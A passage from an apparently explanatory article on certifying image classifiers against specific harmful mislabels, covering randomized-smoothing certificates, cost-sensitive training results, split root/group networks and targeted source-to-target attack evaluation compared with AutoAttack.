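where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 70% of the copies "cat", 25% "dog" and 1% "truck". The distance is 0.30 for "dog" and 0.71 for "truck". The usual certificate considers only the strongest rival, so it also stops at 0.30. At a bound of 0.5, this cat has no general certificate but does have one against "truck".

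For a set of wrong labels, such as all vehicles, the formula uses the label with the largest share. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, the result holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Certifying many labels at once means allowing for more possible sampling errors, which shortens the distance slightly. With 100,000 copies, an error rate of 0.1% and σ = 0.5, certifying 999 labels that never appear, instead of one, shortens it by about 0.04. Smoothing can reuse the same noisy copies for all 999 labels, whereas a solver would have to check each label separately.

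Xin and colleagues also trained networks to increase these distances for pairs of labels where a mistake is more harmful. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 cats certified at a distance of 0.5. SmoothAdv combines smoothing with adversarial training.

| Training | Cat not labelled "dog" | Cat keeps its label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 50.4% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.1% | 27.1% | 66.9% |
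| SmoothAdv, extra weight on cats | 80.4% | 53.5% | 66.1% |
| New method | 92.4% | 54.8% | 67.3–67.5% |

Most of the improvement over SmoothAdv comes from giving cats more weight, which requires no information about wrong labels. Aiming at cat → dog adds another 12 points for that pair. When the goal is to protect cats from every wrong label, the new method adds only 1.3 points.

The 92.4% figure needs some caution. The paper gives mislabelled images a distance of zero, so the figure would mean that the network labelled at least 92.4% of the cats correctly, although it was right on only 67.3% of all images. The network may well have labelled many other animals as cats, or the calculation may have counted cats that the network mislabelled as something other than a dog.

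The paper's separate measure of cost doesn't resolve this. For a single pair, the cost should be proportional to the share of cats without a certificate, but the published values aren't. Training with noise alone left 49.6% of cats without a certificate and had a cost of 0.18, while SmoothAdv left 42.9% and had a cost of 0.38.

The method's main gain over Zhang and Evans's was in accuracy. In a direct comparison at a distance of 0.25, it certified 93.5% of cats against "dog" with an overall accuracy of 80.9%, while theirs certified 92.4% with an accuracy of 61.2%.

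One experiment used photographs of skin lesions, with a cost of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. The new method certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive cases, against 21.1% for the best standard method. Even without an attack, it recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, though this was up from 25.0%.

On ImageNet, Xin and colleagues protected chosen true classes, such as "street sign", against all other labels and did not test single pairs. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025), another recent paper on smoothing, also deals with true classes and bounds the error rate of the worst one. Such a bound can show that images of cats are poorly protected, but not whether they are at risk of being labeled "dog" or "truck".

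### Splitting the decision between networks

A developer can also build the classifier so that one check rules out several wrong labels. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) used one network, called the root, to choose a group of classes and another to pick a class within that group. For CIFAR-10, they took the two groups, living and non-living things, from the confusion matrix of an adversarially trained network.

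With this design, an attack can get a cat image labeled "truck" only by changing the root's choice. A proof that this choice can't change therefore rules out all four vehicle labels for that image. It doesn't rule out "dog", which depends on the second network.

The second network has fewer labels to consider, which can increase its safe distance. Removing a label widens the gap between the correct label and the next one only if the removed label was a strong rival. In a test with subsets of the CIFAR-10 labels, the average certified distance increased as the number of labels fell. However, the whole system is only as robust as its weakest network, since an attacker needs to fool just one of them.

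| Data and model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single network | 98.8% | 87.1% |
| MNIST, split decision | 97.5% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, single network | 83.7% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, published single network | 84.0% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10, split decision | 85.4% | 45.5% |

The split lowered accuracy on MNIST, where the groups came from clusters in a network's internal representation and one group contained 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by 6.7 points over the researchers' own single network but by only 0.7 over the published one. The CIFAR-10 root chose the right group for 84.3% of attacked images, so the attack could send roughly one in six to the wrong group. Every animal sent to the wrong group gets a vehicle label, which could make the split a poor choice when such mistakes are the most harmful.

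### Aiming attacks at the chosen label

Exact proofs are infeasible for most large networks, so developers often have to rely on targeted attacks. In a source-to-target evaluation, the developer attacks every image once for each wrong label and records the success rates in a table, with a row for each true label and a column for each wrong one. One image can count in several cells, because the classifier may label the same cat a dog after one attack and a truck after another. A row can therefore add up to more than 100%, unlike a row of the ordinary confusion matrix under attack.

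The full evaluation takes 90,000 attacks for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and almost 50 million for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Aiming only at "truck" takes at most one attack per image, or a few with restarts, even with 1,000 classes. Grouping by wrong label helps here because it narrows the choice of target.

AutoAttack does not replace this test. For each image, its targeted attacks try only the nine wrong labels that the model ranks highest. That covers every wrong label when there are ten classes, but it leaves 90 labels without a targeted attack when there are 100 classes, and 990 when there are 1,000. Trying only the high-ranking labels is a sensible way to estimate overall robust accuracy, because they are usually the easiest to reach.

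AutoAttack is a poor way to test whether a classifier can be made to produce a particular wrong label. If "fire engine" ranks 400th among the classifier's labels for a photograph of a hen, AutoAttack's targeted runs won't try it. The program also stops attacking an image once any attack succeeds, so if the classifier has already labeled the hen "rooster", AutoAttack counts a failure and doesn't test the photograph further. A developer worried about "fire engine" has to make it the target for every image, including those already misclassified under AutoAttack.
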